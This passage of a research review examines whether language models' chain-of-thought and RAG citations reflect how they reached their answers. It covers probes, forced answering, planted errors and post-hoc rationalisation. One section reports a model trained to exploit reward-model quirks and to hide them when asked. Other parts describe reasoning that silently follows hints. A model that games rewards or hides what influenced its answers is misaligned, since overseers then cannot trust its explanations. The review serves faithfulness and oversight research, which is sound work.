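The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The substitute leaves out part of the computation, so they can't rule out a hidden calculation in the calculator case. The substitute also copies the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words to draw on, without explaining it, so the graph can show that the hint produced 0.8 but not why the model used the hint. The researchers also already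 had a good idea of what they would find, and an auditor checking an unfamiliar answer would not have one.

### Training on reasons written from the answer

Some training methods deliberately have models write reasons for answers they have already been given. Developers often have many questions with correct answers but few worked solutions. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues proposed a remedy called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). A model attempts each question, and the developers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. When the model fails, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there, a step Zelikman and colleagues called rationalisation. The developers then remove the answer from the question and train the model on the solution as if it had found it unaided.

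This lets a model learn from problems it couldn't solve. But Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that reasoning written this way is a poor example to copy. A writer who can see the answer goes straight to it without exploring, but the student model will have to explore because it won't have the answer.

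They measure the problem partly by how much the answer guides each word. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the reasoning, with R₍<t₎ the part written before token t. If H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, their "trajectory anchoring" is the average over all tokens of

H(next token | Q, R₍<t₎) − H(next token | Q, A, R₍<t₎)

Suppose the model gives each of two words a 50% probability without the answer, but gives one of them 100% with the answer. Its uncertainty falls from one bit to zero, so this token contributes one bit to the average. A high average means that the answer influenced the text, even if the text never states it.

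Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words its reasoning shared with the answer but increased trajectory anchoring. They compare this to telling a person not to think about something. A simpler explanation may be that a writer has to keep consulting the answer to avoid giving it away.

Their own method has the model first write an outline of labelled steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack", with descriptions like "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5", and then fill it in. This lowered all their measures of dependence on the answer, and training on the results beat the hide-the-answer methods by up to 10 percentage points. But the model can still see the answer at both stages, so the text, though better for training, is not a true record of how anyone found the answer. Keeping only the solutions that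 a model finds unaided would avoid this problem but would lose the hardest questions.

Other researchers train models to reason post hoc so that they can test detectors on them. Liu and colleagues call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and worms that biologists study. They trained an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on three kinds of puzzle that a similar-sized model usually failed without a chain of thought. They added "The answer is" and the correct number to each question, and trained the model to write out a full solution anyway, using 5,000 examples of each kind of puzzle.

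One of their detectors compares p, the probability of the model's answer after its chain of thought, with q, the probability of the same answer when the model has to respond without one:

Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A score near 0 suggests that the model didn't need the chain, and a score near 1 suggests that it did. Of the two other detectors, one rewords the chain and the other replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. Liu and colleagues report that the three detectors together could distinguish post-hoc reasoning from the other faults the researchers had trained into models. However, the necessity score can mislead when the model is nearly certain. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.90, the score is 0.83, although the model would almost always give the same answer without the chain.

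A model given the answer in its prompt could still work through the problem and rely on its own result, so Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that reasoning can't contribute to an answer already supplied. Their training solutions were ordinary ones that a larger model had checked, not reasons written backwards from the answer. Their model therefore learned to write sound reasoning that it didn't need. STaR's rationalisation step instead trains a model on backward reasoning for questions it will later have to answer unaided.

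### Telling concealment from confabulation in a model

Evidence that a model registered an influence is not enough to show that the model is concealing it. The shoppers knew where each pair of stockings lay, but did not realise that position affected their choice. A researcher would also have to show that the model's activations represent the influence as a reason for its answer, and that this representation affects what its explanation leaves out.

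One model that Lindsey and colleagues studied comes close. Other researchers had trained it to exploit the quirks of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One supposed quirk was that the reward model gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised any mention of the quirks, so the model did not disclose them when asked. A feature representing the quirks was active in all 100 test conversations, and suppressing the related features cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model therefore represented the real influence and acted on it, but had been trained not to say so. Researchers could test the remaining link, between these features and the model's explanation, by suppressing them while the model explains itself and checking whether the explanation changes.

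The addition example looks more like confabulation. A researcher could check by asking Claude how a different model added 36 and 59. If Claude gives the same account, it is probably applying a general theory of addition rather than reporting on itself. Confabulation is also the more likely explanation when researchers alter a model's activations to push it towards an answer and the model invents false premises to support that answer, because the prompt contains no source for the answer that the model could be hiding.

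In the expert's note example, the researcher could ask the model whether the note affected its answer, and assure it that using the note was allowed. A concealing model might then admit it. But a "yes" alone would prove little, since Nisbett and Wilson's students also agreed when researchers suggested an influence. The researcher should compare questions where the note changed the answer with questions where it didn't. If the model answers "yes" much more often when the note changed the answer, it has some access to the influence, and its earlier silence looks more like concealment. If it answers "yes" equally often, it is probably guessing.

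Many practical conclusions don't depend on the result. Researchers can measure how often models fail to mention a hint without knowing why. A user can still check whether the derivation supports B. If a lender's model gives the wrong reason for refusing credit, the letter the lender sends is still inaccurate.

The difference between concealment and confabulation matters to developers trying to fix the problem. If a model has access to what really influenced its answer and leaves it out, rewarding candour may help. If it has no such access, the same reward may only teach it to give more convincing guesses. Concealment is also a reason to doubt the model's statements on other subjects, while confabulation mainly casts doubt on its statements about itself.

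## Testing when the answer was fixed

Researchers mostly use two methods to find out when a model settled on its answer, neither of which relies on the model's own account. In forced answering, they cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer at once. In probing, they try to predict the answer from the model's activations. If a fixed answer is one the model would give when stopped, forced answering measures this directly and probing only indirectly.

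### Interrupting the model

The researcher first lets the model write a complete chain of thought and splits it into sentences. Next, they give the model the question without any reasoning, add the marker that ends its reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record its answer. They repeat this with the first sentence of the reasoning included, then the first two, and so on until all of it is included. This gives a list of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after all of it. The answer is fixed at the first entry that matches every entry after it.

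*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B is told that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and is asked for Allen's age in ten years. The model wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning and got the right answer, 109. When stopped after 0, 128, 256 and 384 tokens, it answered 99, 99, 112 and 119. From 512 tokens onwards it always answered 109, so about half of its reasoning came after the answer was fixed. Its first answer, 99, is Allen's current age, so the model had apparently done all but the last step before writing anything.

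Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied this method to several open models. They report that the smallest, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. But the results varied greatly between their four tasks:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change (share of reasoning) |
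|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 856 (57%) |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 867 (43%) |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 (45%) |
| Numerical problems | 24% | 1,193 (52%) |

The paper's title fits the choice of tools much better than the numerical problems, where the model usually changed its answer at least once.

These figures count a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences. This smoothing reduced Qwen3-4B's answer changes from about seven per numerical problem to fewer than two. Smoothing makes sense if brief changes are noise, but it also affects when the answer seems to have been fixed. On the multiple-choice questions, it raised the average number of tokens after the last change from 555 to 867.

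An answer that is fixed early can still be wrong. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that, after its answer was fixed, Qwen3.5-9B wrote 54% of its reasoning on one set of problems and 64% on another. When the final answer was wrong, the share was 59%.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning that settles its answer. They forced the model to answer after each sentence and recorded how much probability it gave that answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, but often after only 13 to 23% in a version of Google's Gemma 4.

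Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this on competition mathematics by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of those before it and cut off the rest of the reasoning. When they changed half the numbers instead, the model kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively.

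The comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because a model with damaged later reasoning could still read the intact earlier part. But wrong numbers in the later part, which supposedly had no effect, changed the answer in 28% of runs. Errors in later reasoning may therefore do harm even if correct later reasoning adds nothing.

They also dropped every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. That suited a study of how reasoning produces answers, but it removed many of the cases in which the answer was fixed from the start, so their results can't show how common those cases are.

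### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

The probe that Cox and colleagues built reads the activations just before the chain of thought. If x stands for those activations on a new question, and μ_yes and μ_no for their averages over questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", this difference-of-means probe is

w = μ_yes − μ_no

score = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

A higher score predicts "yes". The researchers calculated w from 500 questions on each task and tested it on another 500. They measured its success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every "yes" question scores above every "no" question.

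They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The AUC was at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether an action is socially acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

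Reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers during the chain of thought. This explains the differences between tasks fairly well, but not the differences between models on the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, going from 65% to 90% correct, yet it had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B stayed at 62% and had the lowest. The smaller model may often have been guessing, and no probe can predict a guess that the model makes later by chance.

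To check whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote. Adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model, and a model reduced to answering yes-or-no questions at random would change about half its answers. As a control, they also added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Adding the multiple of w changed more answers in every case. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where the random vectors changed fewer answers.

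The altered models often wrote reasons that suited their new answers. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, one model originally stated a true premise and answered correctly. After it was altered, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. Other models kept true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

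Neat rationalisations like the one about Messi were a minority. GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 altered answers and found 47 with a false premise that supported the answer and 40 with true premises that did not support it. Another 108 had both faults, and such answers became more common as the push grew stronger.

The pushes continued through the final answer, so they may have partly forced the word "yes" or "no" directly instead of changing an earlier decision. Stopping the pushes just before the answer would help separate these effects, but Cox and colleagues leave that test for later work.

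They had much less success with a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there pushing along w changed barely more answers than pushing in a random direction. They suspect that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on the written chain of thought.

But other decisions may be easier to change in reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether such models would call a software tool, sometimes before the models had written any reasoning. Pushing the models' activations along the direction for that decision reversed it in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often justified the new choice in their reasoning. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* found similar rationalising in three model families, but less on step-by-step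 mathematics. Together with Datta and colleagues' results on tools and numerical problems, these findings suggest that models often make simple choices early but work out calculations as they write.

### When the text reveals the answer

A model may be able to answer long before its reasoning shows which answer it favours. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. It used three methods to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. These were a probe of the model's activations, forced answering, which makes the model answer at that point, and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported which option the tested model seemed to have chosen. The probe had to combine activations from many tokens to work well. For R1, it averaged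 88% accuracy on general-knowledge questions, compared with 32% for a probe that used one token at a time.

On those general-knowledge questions, from the MMLU-Redux test, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor needed much more text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. For R1, Boppana and colleagues found that the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The figure for the easier MMLU-Redux questions is large because the monitor's accuracy rose while the probe, already accurate, had little room to improve. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast.

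Part of the gap arises because the researchers told the monitor not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned toward an answer. Someone who knew the subject could often have predicted R1's answer to an easy question without reading any reasoning, because R1 was likely to be right. So the gap shows only that the text had not yet indicated an answer, not that the model was hiding one.

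The results also varied with model size. Boppana and colleagues tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On the general-knowledge questions, the probe's accuracy for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe for R1 was accurate almost from the start. A smaller model may need to reason through a question that a large one can answer from memory. It is therefore risky to extend the results to the newest closed models, which can do more without writing anything. Outside researchers can't probe those models because they can't access the activations.

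Moments of backtracking, realisation or reconsideration, such as "Wait, that's wrong", are more common when a model is uncertain, but they also occur when the probe is confident of the final answer from the start. In 215 of R1's 522 general-knowledge answers, the probe started with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that. These answers had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The claim in the paper's abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts in confidence is therefore an overstatement.

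The link is even weaker within a single answer. On general-knowledge questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's confidence as at other times, but not on the science questions. Scalena and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b often hedged and rechecked after its answer had stabilised. The word "wait" is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is still undecided.

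### Decodable is not the same as decided

A probe can correctly detect a leaning that the model later abandons. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which followed the rules of Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after R1 had gone through all the options. At step 38, R1's reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and R1 changed its answer. Scalena and colleagues found the same kind of revision using forced answering. Many chains contained a confident guess that the model later dropped, and those chains were more than twice as long as chains that went straight to the final answer.

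The probe could also be detecting something about the question rather than the answer. When Cox and colleagues translated their directions into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible", not labels for an answer. A model may register that an iPhone doesn't belong in the Second World War before it has answered anything. In that case the distinction hardly matters, because the concept determines the answer.

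In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", the oracle read "walk" from the activations at the tokens just before the recommendation.

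Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. But an override in the last few tokens would be surprisingly late. The oracle may instead have detected that the distance was short. Six runs are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the oracle was also very sensitive to how the question was worded. In a check on 16 runs that ended with "walk", where the activations included the recommendation itself, the oracle was right twice when asked what answer the model would give and 11 times when asked to choose between walking and driving.

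A probe for the final answer may also detect the word the model is about to write. When a model compares several candidates, it has to write each one out, and just before it does, its activations must contain what it needs to write that candidate. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes to predict the next candidate and the final answer from the same token. They used puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B almost always solved, and chose tokens just before it wrote a wrong candidate. The probes predicted that candidate 97% of the time (chance was 23%), but the final answer only 22% of the time (chance was 19%).

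The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B general-knowledge questions. The final answer was much easier to predict than the next option, and they could predict it well above chance even before any option appeared in the reasoning. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not just detecting the correct option. The researchers can't say what caused the reversal, because the model, the questions and the type of probe all changed together.

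Forced answering has the opposite weakness: it can make an early answer look late. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct 100 addition problems. It got 98% right with no reasoning, 17% when stopped two-thirds of the way through its own reasoning, and 95% at the end. The model may have given a partial result because it was interrupted halfway through a column of digits, and it probably hadn't lost the answer. A researcher looking for the last change in the answer would conclude that the model settled on the sum near the end, although it could have given the sum at once.

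The way researchers force an answer also matters. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport, even though the probe had predicted its final answers on that task with an AUC of 0.96. Confusion over the ellipsis may explain part of this, since the model got 78% of the sport questions right when the prompt asked for only the answer.

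A probe's score also needs a baseline, because the text can give clues to the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can act or abstain, and compares a probe with a prediction from the text alone. The text-only prediction had an AUC of 0.63. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. Without the text-only baseline, 0.68 might have looked like the beginning of a decision.

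### Dating the answer below the expert's note

A researcher could test when the model in the running example settled on B by forcing an answer before the derivation begins, many times with the expert's note and many times without it. Suppose the model gives B in 90 of 100 attempts with the note and 15 of 100 without it. Then the note has usually settled the answer before the derivation starts, and a derivation written as if it led to B is misleading about whether the reasons or the conclusion came first. If the model instead gives C at the start and switches to B after one doubtful step, the derivation was not retrofitted to a conclusion already in place.

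A probe could help if forced answers kept giving partial results. It would have to be more accurate than a prediction from the text alone, and match the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. The researcher should also avoid testing the probe just before the model names an option.

Even a clear result doesn't show whether the derivation is sound, or whether the model would have dropped B if a step had failed. The derivation may also have become the model's reason for keeping the answer, as a scan can become a doctor's reason for keeping a first guess. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that most of the reasoning in four models did not change their early decision to refuse or comply with a request. But according to the paper, an early decision is not a failure in itself, because some requests are so clear that a model can decide correctly at once.

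A model that reaches B only in its last few sentences may still have been following the note, and a reader could not tell from the derivation.

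## Testing whether the answer depends on the stated reasons or sources

Knowing when a model settled on its answer doesn't show whether the answer depends on its reasoning. To test that, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. If an answer depends on the line "511 + 30 = 541", changing 541 to 641 should make the answer 100 too high.

The same test works on sources. A researcher can remove a document that a model cites, or replace it with a document that contradicts it, and ask the question again.

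### Planting a mistake

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) established the basic design of these experiments. In one of its questions, 30% of the imaginary Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning and let it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

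The effect of such mistakes depended on the task. Averaged over the points in the chain where the researchers planted them, they changed roughly half the answers to algebra problems but only about 7% of the answers to easy science questions. Reasoning was rarely necessary for those science questions, since the model got 96% of them right without it. But answers can also depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet only the algebra answers depended more on the chain.

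Lanham and colleagues also checked whether a chain might help for reasons unrelated to its content. Replacing it with a row of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time did not explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference, so the model was probably not encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than one with 175 billion to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when a faithful explanation matters, as in medicine. But a doctor who can check the argument may do better with the more accurate model, even if its answer doesn't depend on the reasoning it wrote.

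A planted mistake can also change a model's answer even if the model ignores the reasoning steps, because many chains end by stating the answer and the model may simply copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this on school maths problems by keeping every step correct but putting a wrong answer in the last line. A small model, Phi-3-mini, gave that wrong answer 47% of the time and never gave the right one, although it got 33% right when the last line was correct. An experimenter who changes both the steps and the last line can't tell which one the model followed.

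### Changing one figure in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, chose a task that a model might be able to do without writing anything, adding two three-digit numbers. They used GPT-OSS-20B and told it to add stepwise. Because its wording varied, they produced 256 chains in one fixed format that differed only in the numbers. For 111 + 435, the main part of the chain is:

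111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

The researchers changed one figure at a time and checked what the model wrote next. If the second 511 becomes 611, for example, a model that follows the text should write 641 instead of 541.

On average, the altered figure carried through 39.3% of the time. After the last addition, the model only has to copy the total into "So the sum is", but it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. Kang and colleagues conclude that at least half the time the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain.

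That conclusion goes too far, because each change left the chain inconsistent. If the total after "541 + 5" becomes 646, the model can still add 541 and 5 and get 546 from the chain itself. The paper's appendix suggests this matters a great deal. In the example above, 511 appears twice. Changing only the first copy altered the next sum 9.4% of the time, changing only the second altered it 21.1% of the time, and changing both always altered it. Similarly, changing only the last mention of the total never affected the answer the model gives the user, but changing the last two mentions affected it 99.2% of the time. When two copies of a figure agreed, the model almost always followed them, although it could still have worked out the right sum from the question.

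Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after a change. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | Example | Labelled by people | Labelled by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: it acknowledged the error and fixed it | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: it carried the error to a wrong answer | 352 + 70 = 822, so the sum is 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
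| Recovery: it added an unnecessary step that cancelled the error | 252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325, so the sum is 427 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: it reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 598 + 3 = 601, "So the sum is 901?" | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 continuations came from only five addition problems, so Claude's figures are probably the better guide to how common each kind is.

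Kang and colleagues treat correction and follow-through as signs of real reasoning, and recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. Override is strong evidence of this, because nothing in the altered steps leads to 901. Recovery is weaker evidence, because the model can recover from a stray 500 using only the fact that 500 − 325 is 175, without having computed the final sum. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that corrections are ambiguous too. The model may be responding to the error in 112 + 100 = 812, or to a mismatch between 812 and a total it has already computed.

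### When the test changes the model's route

The many corrections suggested another explanation for the low rate of 39.3%. The model might normally rely on its steps but stop relying on one when a researcher damages it. Kang and colleagues tested this in two experiments, mainly on the step that adds the tens.

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, each working on the activations from the layer below. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues left the written figure alone and inserted the activations for an altered figure at a single layer. The model tended to give the altered sum when they did this between about layer 5 and layer 19, and mostly kept the original sum when they did it earlier or later. The researchers think the early layers detect that a figure doesn't fit, so a change can affect the answer if it is inserted after that point but before the model has committed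 to one.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the model's attention to earlier words in intact chains for 20 other addition problems, then forced the model to use those attention patterns on chains with an altered figure. The model then followed the altered figure 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could adjust. Since any borrowed pattern might disturb the model, they also tried patterns from 20 altered chains, and it followed the altered figure only 14.7% of the time.

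Planting mistakes in a model's reasoning can understate how much the model depends on that reasoning. The model may be like an accountant who normally copies totals from a ledger but adds up the columns herself when she sees a figure that can't be right. Someone who tested her only with doctored ledgers would conclude that she never relies on them.

The evidence for this is good at the step that adds the tens, but less clear elsewhere. When the model copied the total, both kinds of borrowed pattern made it follow the altered figure less often than with free attention. The researchers also don't know how the model marks a suspicious figure. Subtracting an activation direction linked to backtracking raised the rate at which the model followed altered figures from 21.1% to 56.6%, but altered figures did not, on average, move the activations in that direction.

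Kang and colleagues also criticise Lanham and colleagues for judging dependence by whether the final answer changes. A model can use the text either by following an error in it or by correcting the error, but its answer changes only if it follows the error.

### Should a model follow a planted mistake?

The accountant was right to ignore the bad figure, and a model that can compute 112 + 100 = 212 should likewise ignore a planted 812. A model that follows every planted mistake may simply be bad at detecting them.

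A model can also respond to a change without changing its answer, so a researcher who looks only at final answers would miss the response. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text or characters into a model's reasoning often lengthened the rest of the chain by more than 50%, even where accuracy did not fall much.

Jia and Mu (September 2026) showed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that the result depends strongly on the task's difficulty. They took chains of reasoning that had led to a right answer, changed one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B carried an altered number through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs on school maths problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic with many operations. On the school problems, the kind of mistake mattered much less, with false statements in words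 leading to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time.

The same thing happened across general-knowledge subjects, all with four-option questions. Gemma followed planted mistakes in 7.5% of runs on high-school psychology and 53.7% on "global facts". Llama-3.1-8B also followed more mistakes on harder sets of questions. A small DeepSeek reasoning model followed far fewer mistakes. It followed more on school maths, which was harder for it, than on general knowledge.

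Some of these figures are probably too high. In a random sample of the hard puzzles, automatic labelling gave a rate of 44%, while two human readers found 24%. But the overall pattern holds, because the readers still found more follow-through on those puzzles than on general knowledge (15%) or school maths (none).

Jia and Mu describe written reasoning as decorative on easy tasks and load-bearing on hard ones. This fits the results of Datta and colleagues on tool choices and numerical problems. But how often a model follows a planted mistake depends on both how much it uses the text and how well it spots mistakes. A student who works entirely from her notes but checks each line would correct a planted mistake in an easy problem, and by this test her notes would count as decorative. Jia and Mu accept that a model can ignore a planted mistake even if its original reasoning was faithful.

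Unchanged answers and unfaithful reasoning can occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial belief was strong, but were more likely to reason unfaithfully when it was weak.

A fairer test would make an edit the model has no reason to reject. A researcher could change a premise in both the question and the chain, or replace one reasonable judgement with another. Suppose the derivation in the running example rejects C as "less plausible" than B. The researcher could reverse that judgement everywhere it appears, remove any line that names B as the answer, and see whether the model chooses C. They should also reword the judgement without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the answer as often as the reversal does, the model is probably reacting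 to the edit itself and not to the reason.

### Steering an answer without explaining it

Even if an answer depends on the written reasoning, that reasoning may leave out what led to the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that favoured one option, such as a professor's opinion. They measured how much probability the model gave its final answer after each reasoning step.

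In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on R1's output, confidence in the cued answer rose during the chain of thought, even when the chain never acknowledged the cue. The reasoning seems to have steered the model towards that answer without disclosing why. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, confidence was high before the first step and stayed high throughout, so the reasoning seems to have had little left to influence, even though some chains credited the cue.

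Without cues, models trained on R1's output changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for full reasoning models. Their confidence often jumped on the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the whole chain. But the last step may simply have stated the answer, and *The Last Word Often Wins* suggests that this can be enough to sway a small model.

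Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought separately from whether the chain discloses what influenced the answer. Where the model had followed a hint without mentioning it, they replaced the chain with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. If the model then no longer gives the hinted answer, the hint alone was not enough to produce it, so the chain must have contributed something, unless the dots themselves confused the model.

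Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, another paper from September 2026, looked for dependence in the activations. They had five models answer questions both directly and after reasoning, and kept the questions where the two answers agreed. Using features like those in the attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, they identified the features that were active just before the answer in both cases. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the loss of confidence:

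Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | activations without the shared features)

Removing the shared features greatly reduced the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other active features hardly affected it. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted how much the shared features mattered. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In some examples, features that mattered to the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

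Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, and a value near zero as a possible sign of post-hoc rationalisation. This interpretation is hard to accept, because a model that recalled the answer and then wrote reasons for it could well have the same features active both times. The experiment shows that those features support the answer, but not that the written steps activated them. It is useful mainly as a warning that similar activations don't establish a common cause.

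### Supporting a claim and producing it

Many search assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents, adds passages from them to the prompt and instructs the model to cite them. Developers usually check whether each passage supports the claim it is cited for. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that the model may still have answered from what it learned in training and then found a passage to support that answer. They call this post-rationalisation.

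They define a citation as faithful if the document was among those the system retrieved, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Support and causal effect can each occur without the other, as with the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany:

| | The passage led the model to the claim | The model already had the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the claim | The model reads that Berlin is the capital and cites the passage | The model answers from memory and cites a passage that agrees |
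| The passage does not support the claim | The model reads that a German ministry is in Berlin, guesses that Berlin is the capital and cites the passage | The model answers from memory and cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife |

A reader who opens the cited passage can find out whether it supports the claim, but not whether it led the model there.

Some systems write an answer first and search for citations afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, which is true if a citation is supposed to show where a claim came from, but often it is only supposed to show where to check the claim. Scholars regularly look up references for things they already know without being dishonest. A source added later is retrofitted justification when the system presents it as the origin of the answer, for example by claiming to have answered from the user's own documents when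 it only searched them afterwards.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's model for answering questions from documents, for post-rationalisation. They added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so they assumed that if the model cited that document, it was matching words.

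Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is the rate at which one model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations. It doesn't show how many ordinary citations the model added after answering. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead reports it as the share of citations, "up to 57%", that current systems attach after the answer, and the abstract by Wallat and colleagues is easily read that way.

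*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a control that the original lacked. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

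As a control, the researchers checked how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. The added words seemed to work 79 to 90% of the time on passages the model had already cited for another sentence, but this counted any citation of the passage. By that measure, the rate without the added words was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages the model already cited. This comparison is a reason to be cautious about the 55% for Command R+.

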